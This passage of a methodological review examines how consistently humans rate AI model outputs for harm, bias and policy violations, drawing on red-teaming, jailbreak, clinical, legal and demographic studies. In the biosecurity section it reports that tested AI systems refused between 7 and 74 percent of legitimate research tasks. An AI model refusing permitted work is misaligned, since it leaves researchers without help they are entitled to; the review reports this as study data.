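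The study's headline result depends on how raters chose between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. Its attack success rates match the share of ratings at "mildly harmful" or worse, so the cutoff for a successful attack falls where raters disagreed most. By that measure GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, at 27 percent against 19. If only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse counted, GPT-5 would have done slightly better, at 13 percent against 15. The rate would still rise between the two Claude models, from 6 to 8 percent.

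Van Doren and Ford (2025) had already reported on the first batch in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, with different alphas for the same 47,408 ratings. The alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 0.53 in the earlier paper and 0.28 in the later one, while GPT-4o's went from 0.82 to 0.94. The researchers may have changed how they counted refusals or how they weighted the distance between ratings. The later figures for exact agreement seem to treat refusal as a separate label. If refusals had counted as "not at all harmful", chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5, well above the reported 64 percent.

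Van Doren and Ford attribute the low agreement on Claude to its many refusals, because raters in the first batch disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer. This explanation doesn't fit the counts in the later paper, where refusals make up 13 percent of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 63 percent of those for GPT-4o, the model with the highest alpha. But both papers describe Claude as the model that refused most, so either the text or the counts must be wrong.

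Their overall alpha, 0.80, was also higher than the alpha for three of the four models individually. Pooling the models mixes Claude's mostly harmless responses with Pixtral's mostly harmful ones, and raters can tell those apart more easily than they can rank a single model's responses. A paper that reports one alpha for all its models may therefore overstate how well raters can judge any one of them.

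### Small panels

Agreement is often higher in the small sets that researchers label to validate a method. For *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), three people labelled 100 randomly chosen items and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators judged responses from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Kappa for harmfulness ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across the 18 combinations of model and language. The evaluators disagreed about harm on 32 of the 720 English responses and about helpfulness on 69.

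High agreement in a panel this small may mean that the responses were easy to judge, or that the members shared an understanding that isn't in the instructions. A second panel could help distinguish between these explanations, but validation studies rarely include one.

The three raters for *CourtGuard* applied the same written policy to nine sets of responses, most of them to jailbreaks, and their kappa ranged from 0.475 to 1.0. They were unanimous on 92 percent of responses to a jailbreak called DAN, with a kappa of 0.53, and on 80 percent of responses to another, GCG, with a higher kappa of 0.73. If all three labelled every response, these figures imply that about 6 percent of the DAN labels fell in the rarer category, compared with about 41 percent for GCG. A difference in how common harm is can therefore give the set with less unanimous agreement a higher kappa, even when the raters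 and the policy stay the same.

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked 17 pairs of graduate students to compare responses from three small models to the same prompts. The students gave 0 to a harmless response and ranked the others from 1 to 3, with 3 for the most harmful. Each pair settled on a joint answer, so the students' rate of agreement can't be calculated. Two of the paper's authors then rated the responses to 85 of the 984 prompts as a check.

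Atil and colleagues compared the two sets of rankings with rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two rankings have in common on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.66. This is not evidence of close agreement, because the score isn't corrected for chance. Two random orderings of three items have the same first item a third of the time, share two-thirds of their top two on average, and always share all three. With equal weights, as in this study, that averages 0.67. The exact baseline will be different here because harmless responses had no rank.

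*BeaverTails* also asked crowd workers which of two answers was less harmful. They agreed 60.91 percent of the time, far below their rate of agreement on whether an answer was safe and not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. One likely reason is that many pairs contained two answers that were about equally safe or equally bad.

### Policy violations

Most published measurements of agreement on policy violations use social media posts written by people. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examined censored Arabic Facebook posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict. Annotators judged each post once against Facebook's written standards and once by their own opinion of what should be removed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 with the standards and 0.37 without them. This is one of the few comparisons that changed only the question, and it suggests that agreeing on whether a post breaks a policy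 can be easier than agreeing on whether it should be removed.

Agreement also depends on the type of violation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Kappa averaged 0.67 across samples in different languages and 0.49 across samples from English-speaking countries. Raw agreement was above 97 percent when annotators marked scams and adult content. But across the language samples, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently.

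In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, on 120 similar posts, and on none of the posts in a safe set. Most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats.

Professional reviewers may agree more often, but companies publish little about them. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe how the company calculates kappa among its reviewers and treats a low value as a sign that a policy is ambiguous or that training has failed, but they give no kappa values. Their accuracy figures, for adult content, are all relative to a single non-expert reviewer. A majority vote of three was 3.6 percentage points more accurate, but this doesn't show whether the three reviewers agreed most of the time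 or only about half the time.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million entries from the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that volunteer moderators disputed one case in seven. This probably undercounts disagreement, because moderators can see what a colleague has done and many will let stand a decision they would not have made themselves.

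### Bias

The largest body of evidence on bias concerns political slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly every model's answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

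This is agreement between group averages, and individuals can still disagree a great deal. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans think an answer leans left. The party averages are identical, but two people chosen at random will give the same verdict only 52 percent of the time. The survey is good evidence of how the public perceives these models overall, but it can't show how reliably one rater, or three, would identify a slanted answer. Perceived slant is also only one kind of bias.

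The published data are not enough to tell whether raters find it harder to agree on bias or policy violations than on harm. Kappas for policy violations range from about 0.25 to 1.0, which overlaps almost entirely with the range for harm, and individual-level figures for bias are scarce. A fair test would have the same people judge the same responses for harm, bias and policy violations. DICES comes closest, since its raters judged both bias and overall safety.

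### What moves the figures

Agreement depends heavily on which items are rated. In *BabelSafe*, individual raters matched the dataset's labels 88.1 percent of the time on plain starting queries, 82.8 percent on queries that the researchers had refined or disguised, and 72.6 percent on responses written to fall near the edge of a rule. A benchmark can have high agreement because most of its items are obvious, and a deliberately difficult benchmark may look unreliable by comparison.

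Agreement also depends on the number of levels in the rating scale. Ganguli and colleagues got more agreement by reducing five levels to two, and Ferrao and colleagues found that most disagreements on their four-point scale were between neighbouring levels on the same side of the line between safe and harmful. Merging levels increases agreement when raters disagree between the levels being merged. It would help much less in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, where the most common disagreement is between a safe rating and a harmful one.

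A single scale can also combine safety with usefulness. In *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated Japanese models' answers from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant a safety violation and 3 to 5 meant a safe answer of increasing usefulness. The correlations between annotators were 0.67 to 0.70, but some of that reflects agreement about usefulness. Correlation, like Cronbach's alpha, also ignores consistent differences in strictness. In the study's comparison of 12 models, the person who wrote the guidelines decided every case in which the scores differed by two or more or fell on both sides of the safety line, so the published violation rates depend on one person's judgment wherever the annotators disagreed about whether an answer was safe.

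Training probably raises agreement, but none of these studies compares trained and untrained raters on the same items. In *PAM* (2025), nine experienced annotators, five of them with doctorates, rated how well responses complied with a policy. In a trial on 20 examples, annotators tended to mark responses down for poor general quality or for faults in the user's prompt, when the question was only about the policy. Calibration on such examples can correct a shared misunderstanding of the task without making anyone better at judging harm.

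Refusals can raise or lower agreement, depending on how raters have to label them. The two evaluators in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* agreed on every refusal in all three languages. If refusals count as safe, frequent refusals raise percent agreement because they are easy to judge. Van Doren and Ford's raters also had to distinguish a complete refusal from a harmless reply that engaged with the request. This was their most frequent disagreement, even though neither label implies harm.

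### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Form of the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Random sample of attacks on chatbots | 3 | Five levels, reduced to two | Kappa 0.55 |
| *BeaverTails* | Answers to questions | 3.34 on average | Safe or unsafe | 81.68 percent |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts chosen as borderline | 2 or more | Four levels, reduced to two | Kappa 0.55 |
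| *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* | Responses to adversarial prompts | 12 or 17 | Five levels, with refusals marked | Alpha 0.28 to 0.94 |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Responses in three languages | 2 | Harmfulness label | Kappa 0.66 to 0.98 |
| *CourtGuard* | Responses in nine sets, mostly to jailbreaks | 3 | Safe or unsafe under a written policy | Kappa 0.48 to 1.0 |
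| Suzuki and colleagues | Answers to sensitive questions in Japanese | 3 | Five levels, safety and usefulness combined | Correlation 0.67 to 0.70 |

The two kappas of 0.55 in the table measure agreement on different material. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers rated a random sample of whole conversations with no definition of harm, while Ferrao and colleagues' annotators rated single prompts that were hard for classifiers to categorize. These numbers therefore don't show which group would have agreed more on the other's material. Within *CourtGuard*, the same three people applying one policy produced a range of kappas wider than the gap between most of these studies.

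Many evaluations publish no figure for agreement between raters. Pinterest does not publish its kappas, and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives no figure for its staff reviewers. Atil and colleagues' study used joint ratings, so agreement can't be calculated. No one seems to have counted such omissions in AI safety, as surveys in the 1990s did for content analysis. The published figures may also overstate typical agreement, since researchers have more reason to report a kappa of 0.86 than one of 0.3.

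## Do experts agree more than other raters?

Experts in a subject don't consistently agree about what is harmful in it. In published results, agreement in expert panels ranges from worse than chance, which is among the lowest figures in print, to a respectable alpha of about 0.8. Developers often give experts the most serious judgments on the assumption that they will agree.

Researchers seldom compare agreement among experts with agreement among lay people on the same items. More often, they compare the experts' ratings with the lay people's. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of only 0.33 between crowd workers and trained experts, with the crowd workers giving more generous scores. Expert and crowd labels also differ in the DICES dataset. These gaps show that expertise changes people's verdicts, but experts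 may still disagree with one another.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one message about drinking, the user mentions only that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while in another the user complains of heavy drinking and hangovers. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, with 90 from each.

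After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. A written description of each score appeared beside the response.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
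| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All the single-rater ICCs in the table are "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. Averaging the three raters' scores gives ICCs from 0.22 to 0.56, which are "fair" at best. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the model's limits and when the user needs professional help.

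The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to users with ADHD. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference of 0.137 between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256) but small. For scale, the measure is 0.44 when two raters give the same score and the third differs by one point. Comparing the lowest of ten categories with one of the highest also makes a significant result easier to find. The abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the categories with the most disagreement, but disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

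In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and generally passed responses that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made the user close the chat. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that averaging the scores produces a result that doesn't reflect any rater's clinical judgment.

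### Strictness and a narrow range of scores

Low coefficients alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose one rater gives half of the responses a 4 and the other half a 5, and a second rater gives the same responses 2 and 3. They rank the responses in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 1. But ICC(2,1) is only 0.11, and alpha for evenly spaced scores is −0.6, because the two raters always differ by two points, while each rater's own scores differ by at most one.

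Something similar happened on boundaries. Rater C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92 percent, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Their ICC contradicts this, because it is small but clearly above zero, which is possible only if the raters' scores tended, on average, to rise and fall together. They also point out that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases. This is little evidence that the two scored in opposite directions, since Rater C gave a 2 in 92 percent of all cases.

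Removing the constant differences in strictness between raters would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.09 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, according to a rough estimate from the published means and score counts. That is a large increase, but agreement would still be poor. Rater C gave almost every response a 2, which also limits how high the ICC could go because those scores barely distinguish better responses from worse ones.

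The coefficients are also lower when responses vary little in quality, as with the Claude models' mostly harmless responses. If the responses' true quality and the raters' errors both have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the quality variance is only 0.25 and the error variance stays the same, the ICC drops to 0.2. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal experts scored a language model's analysis of court judgments on five-point scales. They were within a point of each other at least 89 percent of the time on every scale, but kappa was unstable because most items got the same score. The psychiatrists' harm scores were also bunched near one end of the scale, so the low ICCs for harm may be partly due to how few responses were dangerous.

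These effects don't explain all of the disagreement. On active listening, the three psychiatrists' mean scores were within 0.4 of a point of each other and the scores were not bunched at the top, but the ICC was still only 0.295, so they disagreed about which responses were better on this measure. This kind of disagreement matters most for training, because developers often train models on comparisons between responses, and a uniformly strict rater can still prefer the same response as everyone else.

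### Who was strict about harm?

Jafari and colleagues' main text and rubric contradict each other on the direction of the two harm scales, severity and likelihood. In the main text, higher scores mean more potential harm, and Rater C's high scores are part of the evidence that this rater has a single demanding outlook. In the rubric, a severity score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The rubric's likelihood scale runs in the same direction.

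The rubric is almost certainly right that higher scores mean less harm, since the raters had it in front of them as they worked. If higher scores had meant more harm, Rater C's mean of 4.73 would imply that nearly every response from four widely used models could be lethal. But in the interview, Rater C said the harm was often a missed opportunity to steer someone towards help.

Rater C was therefore the most lenient about harm and the strictest about boundaries and empathy. Rater B, whose stated priority was engagement, gave the lowest scores on both harm scales, and the "safety-first" Rater A was in between. These scores are compatible with the interviews, because a psychiatrist can look for danger first and seldom find it. But the raters' outlooks predict their scores less well than the paper suggests, and the researchers used the interviews to look for explanations of patterns they had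 already seen. With only three raters, almost any set of differences could be matched to three philosophies.

### The case against adjudication, and a reply

The usual remedy for disagreement is adjudication, in which raters discuss disputed items or another expert decides them. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped, because the psychiatrists had already been through calibration and longer discussion might have led them to conform instead of judging independently. Krippendorff objects to settling doubts by discussion for much the same reason. Jafari and colleagues also argue that the raters understood the rubric but differed in their values, so adjudication would have forced someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Finally, adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer, but Rater B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response."

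The argument about values is weakest for boundaries, the factor they use to illustrate it. The rubric gives a 2 to a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and, where needed, a recommendation to seek professional care. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Raters A and C filled this gap differently. Rater C gave high marks only when the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

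Much of this disagreement would probably disappear if the factor were split into two questions: whether the response states that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. Whether a chatbot should give the reminder every time would still be a question of values, but the psychiatrists' 360 scores would no longer depend on how they answered it.

The study's design also leaves other explanations open. It used three raters, all trained in the United States, and one calibration session. The researchers acknowledge that further calibration might have reduced the differences, and they didn't try adjudication. No psychiatrist rated a response twice, so nobody knows how consistent each one was. Inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement about active listening or correctness, but not Rater C's steady run of 2s on boundaries.

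Some evidence suggests that the split extends beyond these three people. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and the psychiatrists' ratings of safety, empathy and correctness divided almost evenly. But an informal poll can't replace a second calibrated panel. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other experts.

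### A clinical panel that agreed

Clinicians have agreed much more on suicide risk, the subject that Jafari and colleagues found especially contentious. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three rating each conversation. Alpha was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

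The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the form turned their answers into ratings on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. For example, a chatbot that failed to offer a suitable crisis resource when one was needed was rated as having high potential for harm, whatever else it did well. The form settled in advance many questions that the three psychiatrists had to answer for themselves.

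Clinicians agreed far less in an earlier round of the same project. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that their ratings matched only 48 percent of the time on whether the chatbot had detected risk, and 36 percent on whether it had responded with appropriate action. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the benchmark, attributes the good agreement between clinicians and automated judges to narrower questions and a fixed sequence. These changes probably also helped the clinicians agree with one another, although no experiment changed only the rating form.

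Other features of the study favoured agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. Low variety may have reduced alpha for the psychiatrists, but these conversations varied widely in quality, with 31 percent of ratings at "best practice" and 24 percent at "high potential for harm".

Even so, the three clinicians were not unanimous on 25 percent of the ratings, or on 34 percent of those for guiding users to human care. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The form made disagreements less frequent but not milder. All three clinicians agreed on 75 percent of the ratings, and pairs of them agreed 83 percent of the time. OpenAI's figure of 71 to 77 percent for its mental health experts is therefore similar if it counted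 unanimous ratings, but clearly worse if it counted pairs.

### Physicians in HealthBench

The largest body of data on expert agreement comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Physicians, usually two per case, judged whether a response met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. OpenAI had put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 percent, apparently on a measure that gives the rarer verdict equal weight.

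Physicians judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65 percent of cases. Correcting for this gives a Scott's pi a little under 0.4, well below the figure for the Spring Health clinicians.

Differences in personal strictness explain little of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Experts can therefore be about equally strict and still disagree about individual cases, although a panel of three can easily include one person with an unusual standard, as the psychiatrists' panel did on boundaries. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 81.8 percent of the variation to the individual case and treat it as noise. This overstates the noise, because their model doesn't separate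 disagreement about a case from real differences in quality that both physicians noticed.

Missing information predicted disagreement better than medical uncertainty did. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out important context, compared with 13.4 percent where the medicine was unsettled and 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that a matter is unsettled and that a response should reflect this. But the kind of question accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if questions were better written.

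HealthBench also lacks repeat ratings by the same physician. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53 percent of the time. If physicians are even roughly as inconsistent when they grade chatbots, some of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts changing their judgments from day to day.

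### Lawyers

Legal panels show the effect of strictness more clearly. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six people with legal training judge whether descriptions of fictional AI systems complied with articles of the EU AI Act. Each description was scored from 1 to 5 by three of the six, and alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. One of the six was much stricter than the others, and another was more lenient. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept their scores because dropping people after seeing the results would make any panel look more consistent.

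In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49. The experts largely agreed on which answers were better and differed more over how many points to give. A legal panel like this is more useful for ranking two models than for deciding whether either one passes.

### Identifying a hazard and deciding how cautious to be

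Biosecurity researchers distinguish most explicitly between what experts know and what they would permit. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advice on producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. The request looks routine, but the protein is a toxin. A rater who cannot analyse the sequence cannot know this, while specialists who can analyse it should agree that the protein is a toxin.

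Another request in the benchmark is for peptides that bind to a component of cobra venom. It resembles published work on antivenoms. Specialists could agree on every relevant fact and still differ on whether a public chatbot should help. Wintermute and colleagues argue that refusal has "no single correct answer", because it depends on who has access to the model and how much useful research a developer will give up for safety. The systems they tested refused between 7 and 74 percent of such legitimate tasks, which suggests developers have made very different choices.

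*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) assigns correct answers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and sorted them by whether a model should refuse them, and a prompt entered the benchmark only if the reviewers reached consensus after three rounds. Requiring consensus makes the labels easier to defend, but it also removes the prompts that specialists couldn't agree on, so we can't tell from the finished benchmark how common those prompts were.

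Adjudication can also preserve the original disagreement. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), two technical and two operational experts independently scored each plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Another expert joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a likelihood estimate. Researchers can still calculate agreement from the scores given before that expert joined. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to disclose how many graders they used and the graders' qualifications, partly because a small panel's scores may be unreliable.

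Expertise is most useful when a label depends on a fact that a lay rater cannot check, such as what a protein does. Even then, experts can disagree. The psychiatrists' ICC for correctness was only 0.204, although under their rubric they also had to weigh how much an error might influence the user, which is partly a matter of judgment.

Expertise helps much less in deciding how cautious a model should be. Psychiatrists can explain the likely effects of reminding every user that they are talking to a machine, but Raters A and C had the same medical knowledge and still wanted different things from the chatbot. The Spring Health clinicians agreed more often because their form already specified many of those choices. Their alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that clinicians can apply the form's standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard is too cautious or not cautious enough.

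## Do different groups of people judge harm differently?

Groups differ, on average, in how harmful they find the same material. These differences are usually small compared with the disagreements within each group, and knowing a rater's age, gender or ethnicity does little to help predict their next label. Much of the evidence comes from DICES, the dataset that contains the Mount Everest reply. Researchers were still reanalysing this dataset in 2026.

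### Experts and the crowd in DICES

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the main set of 350 conversations, the researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Every rater judged every conversation. The researchers then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. For a second set of 990 conversations, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

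The company's trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines that raters follow, also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert chose each label and five others checked it. In *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared the experts' labels with the majority vote of the 104 raters.

| | Experts say safe | Experts say unsafe |
|---|---|---|
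| Crowd majority says safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority says unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34 percent of the conversations, and the experts were nearly always stricter. Of the conversations the experts called unsafe, the crowd majority called 60 percent safe. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.32.

In one disputed conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replies that it may not be the best one to ask, and asks why the user wants to know. Seventy of the 104 raters considered this safe, but the experts marked it unsafe, citing bias. The experts had marked other deflections safe, including the Mount Everest reply, so the raters could hardly have predicted this verdict.

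Part of the gap probably comes from the experts' knowledge of company rules. Experts and crowd raters cited policy-specific guidelines about equally often, but for different conversations. The correlation between the two groups was 0.39 for those guidelines, compared with 0.66 for harmful content and 0.70 for political affiliation. Correlations by topic ranged from about 0.96 for violence and gore to 0.25 for personal insults, but most topics had too few conversations to be sure of the order.

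### One "yes" in sixteen

Aroyo and colleagues calculated each rater's overall safety label for a conversation from their answers to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. The label was "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if they answered "no" to all 16. Under this rule, 61 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

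The rule is reasonable in principle, because one kind of harm is enough to make a reply dangerous, but it also makes accidental "unsafe" ratings more likely. Suppose a rater thinks a conversation is entirely safe but answers "yes" by accident on 2 percent of questions, and each slip is independent of the others. The chance of making no slips on 16 questions is 0.98¹⁶, or 0.72, so the rater will mark the conversation unsafe 28 percent of the time. With the 24 questions in the larger DICES set, that rises to 38 percent. Accidental "no" answers matter less, because a rater who overlooks one problem in a conversation may still say "yes" to another.

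Nobody has measured the real slip rate. Some slips are likely, because each rater answered 5,600 questions and the median time per conversation was two minutes, a pace at which the whole set takes nearly 12 hours. If tired raters made several slips in the same conversation, those slips would spoil fewer conversations than the calculation implies.

Slips at this rate would be enough to make agreement look very poor. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for DICES. If raters agreed perfectly that 8 percent of the conversations were unsafe and made only these 2 percent slips, about a third of their ratings would still be "unsafe", as in the real data, and alpha would be about 0.17. The real raters can't have agreed this closely, because 24 percent of the conversations got a majority of "unsafe" ratings, and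 random slips would almost never produce a majority among 104 people. Still, the low alpha is weaker evidence of conflicting values than it seems.

Slips can't explain the gap between the crowd and the experts either, because slips make raters look stricter than they are, and the crowd was more lenient than the experts.

Screening raters may have caused the opposite problem. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They inspected the suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone, but a filter like this can still exclude people who sincerely hold a minority view.

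### Race, gender and age in DICES

Homan and colleagues combined the two DICES sets, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings in total, and analysed them with a multilevel model. The model includes a baseline strictness for each rater and a baseline level of risk for each conversation, and estimates the additional effects of race, gender, age and education. This makes it less likely that one harsh rater or one shocking conversation will be mistaken for a group difference.

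Groups can differ widely on a single conversation. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters marked this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical.

Across all the conversations, race alone made little clear difference. It mattered more when combined with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters responded most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters, but only ten of the raters were Indigenous. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent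 about its direction. According to one passage, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while according to the discussion, younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

Letting race interact with the other factors improved the model only slightly, raising the share of variation in ratings it explained from 28 to 30 percent. Demographics account for only part of either figure, because the factors also included the phase of data collection, which made the largest difference. The last phase used new conversations, more of which were unsafe.

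Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tested whether DICES raters split into opposing camps in their labels for bias, and whether any demographic group could account for the split. Most conversations produced no such camps. Ethnicity was the strongest factor where there were camps, but its effect was small. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that members of a group are as divided among themselves as a random set of raters would be. For the 350 conversations, the only statistically significant values were 0.07 for Asian raters and −0.04 for Black raters. Only the size of these values is safe to interpret, because the paper's formula and its explanation give the sign opposite meanings.

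Groups can also be equally strict overall but care about different things. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to each DICES rater's labels and found that safety priorities differed among demographic groups.

### What explains a harm rating?

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected much more information about each rater by asking about their background, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI. They had 100 people in the United States rate 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, where 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 was a request for help with trafficking children.

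These people judged how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to comply with each prompt. They saw no model outputs and had to imagine that the assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. A language model had written the prompts at 11 levels of intended harm, and the researchers drew 64 percent of the final set from the middle three levels, where they expected the most disagreement.

Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved self-harm or crime, explained about 27 percent of the variance in ratings. Raters' traits explained about 2 percent, or about 7 percent when the analysis also included combinations of traits, such as education together with empathy and openness. Ratings were higher among people who used social media more or had more experience of online abuse, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people.

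Li and colleagues argue that the 2 percent is a systematic signal, and that it could never have been large because most of the variation lies between prompts. The signal does seem real, since ten of the 13 traits had statistically significant effects. But most of the prompts were borderline, which probably made traits look more important than they usually are. Prompts that differed more in harm would have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

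A trait model that explains 2 percent of the variance is almost useless for predicting one person's rating. Compared with guessing the average every time, it reduces the typical error by only about 1 percent. The model that explains 7 percent reduces the error by between 3 and 4 percent, and the prompt features reduce it by about 15 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested whether traits matter more for particular kinds of prompt, by letting each trait change the weight of each prompt feature. Several of these effects were significant (for example, liberal raters gave slightly more weight to harm to children), but all were under 0.04 standard deviations. The model with traits, prompt features and these combinations explained 30 percent of the variance, about 3 percentage points more than prompt features alone.

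### Raters in 21 countries

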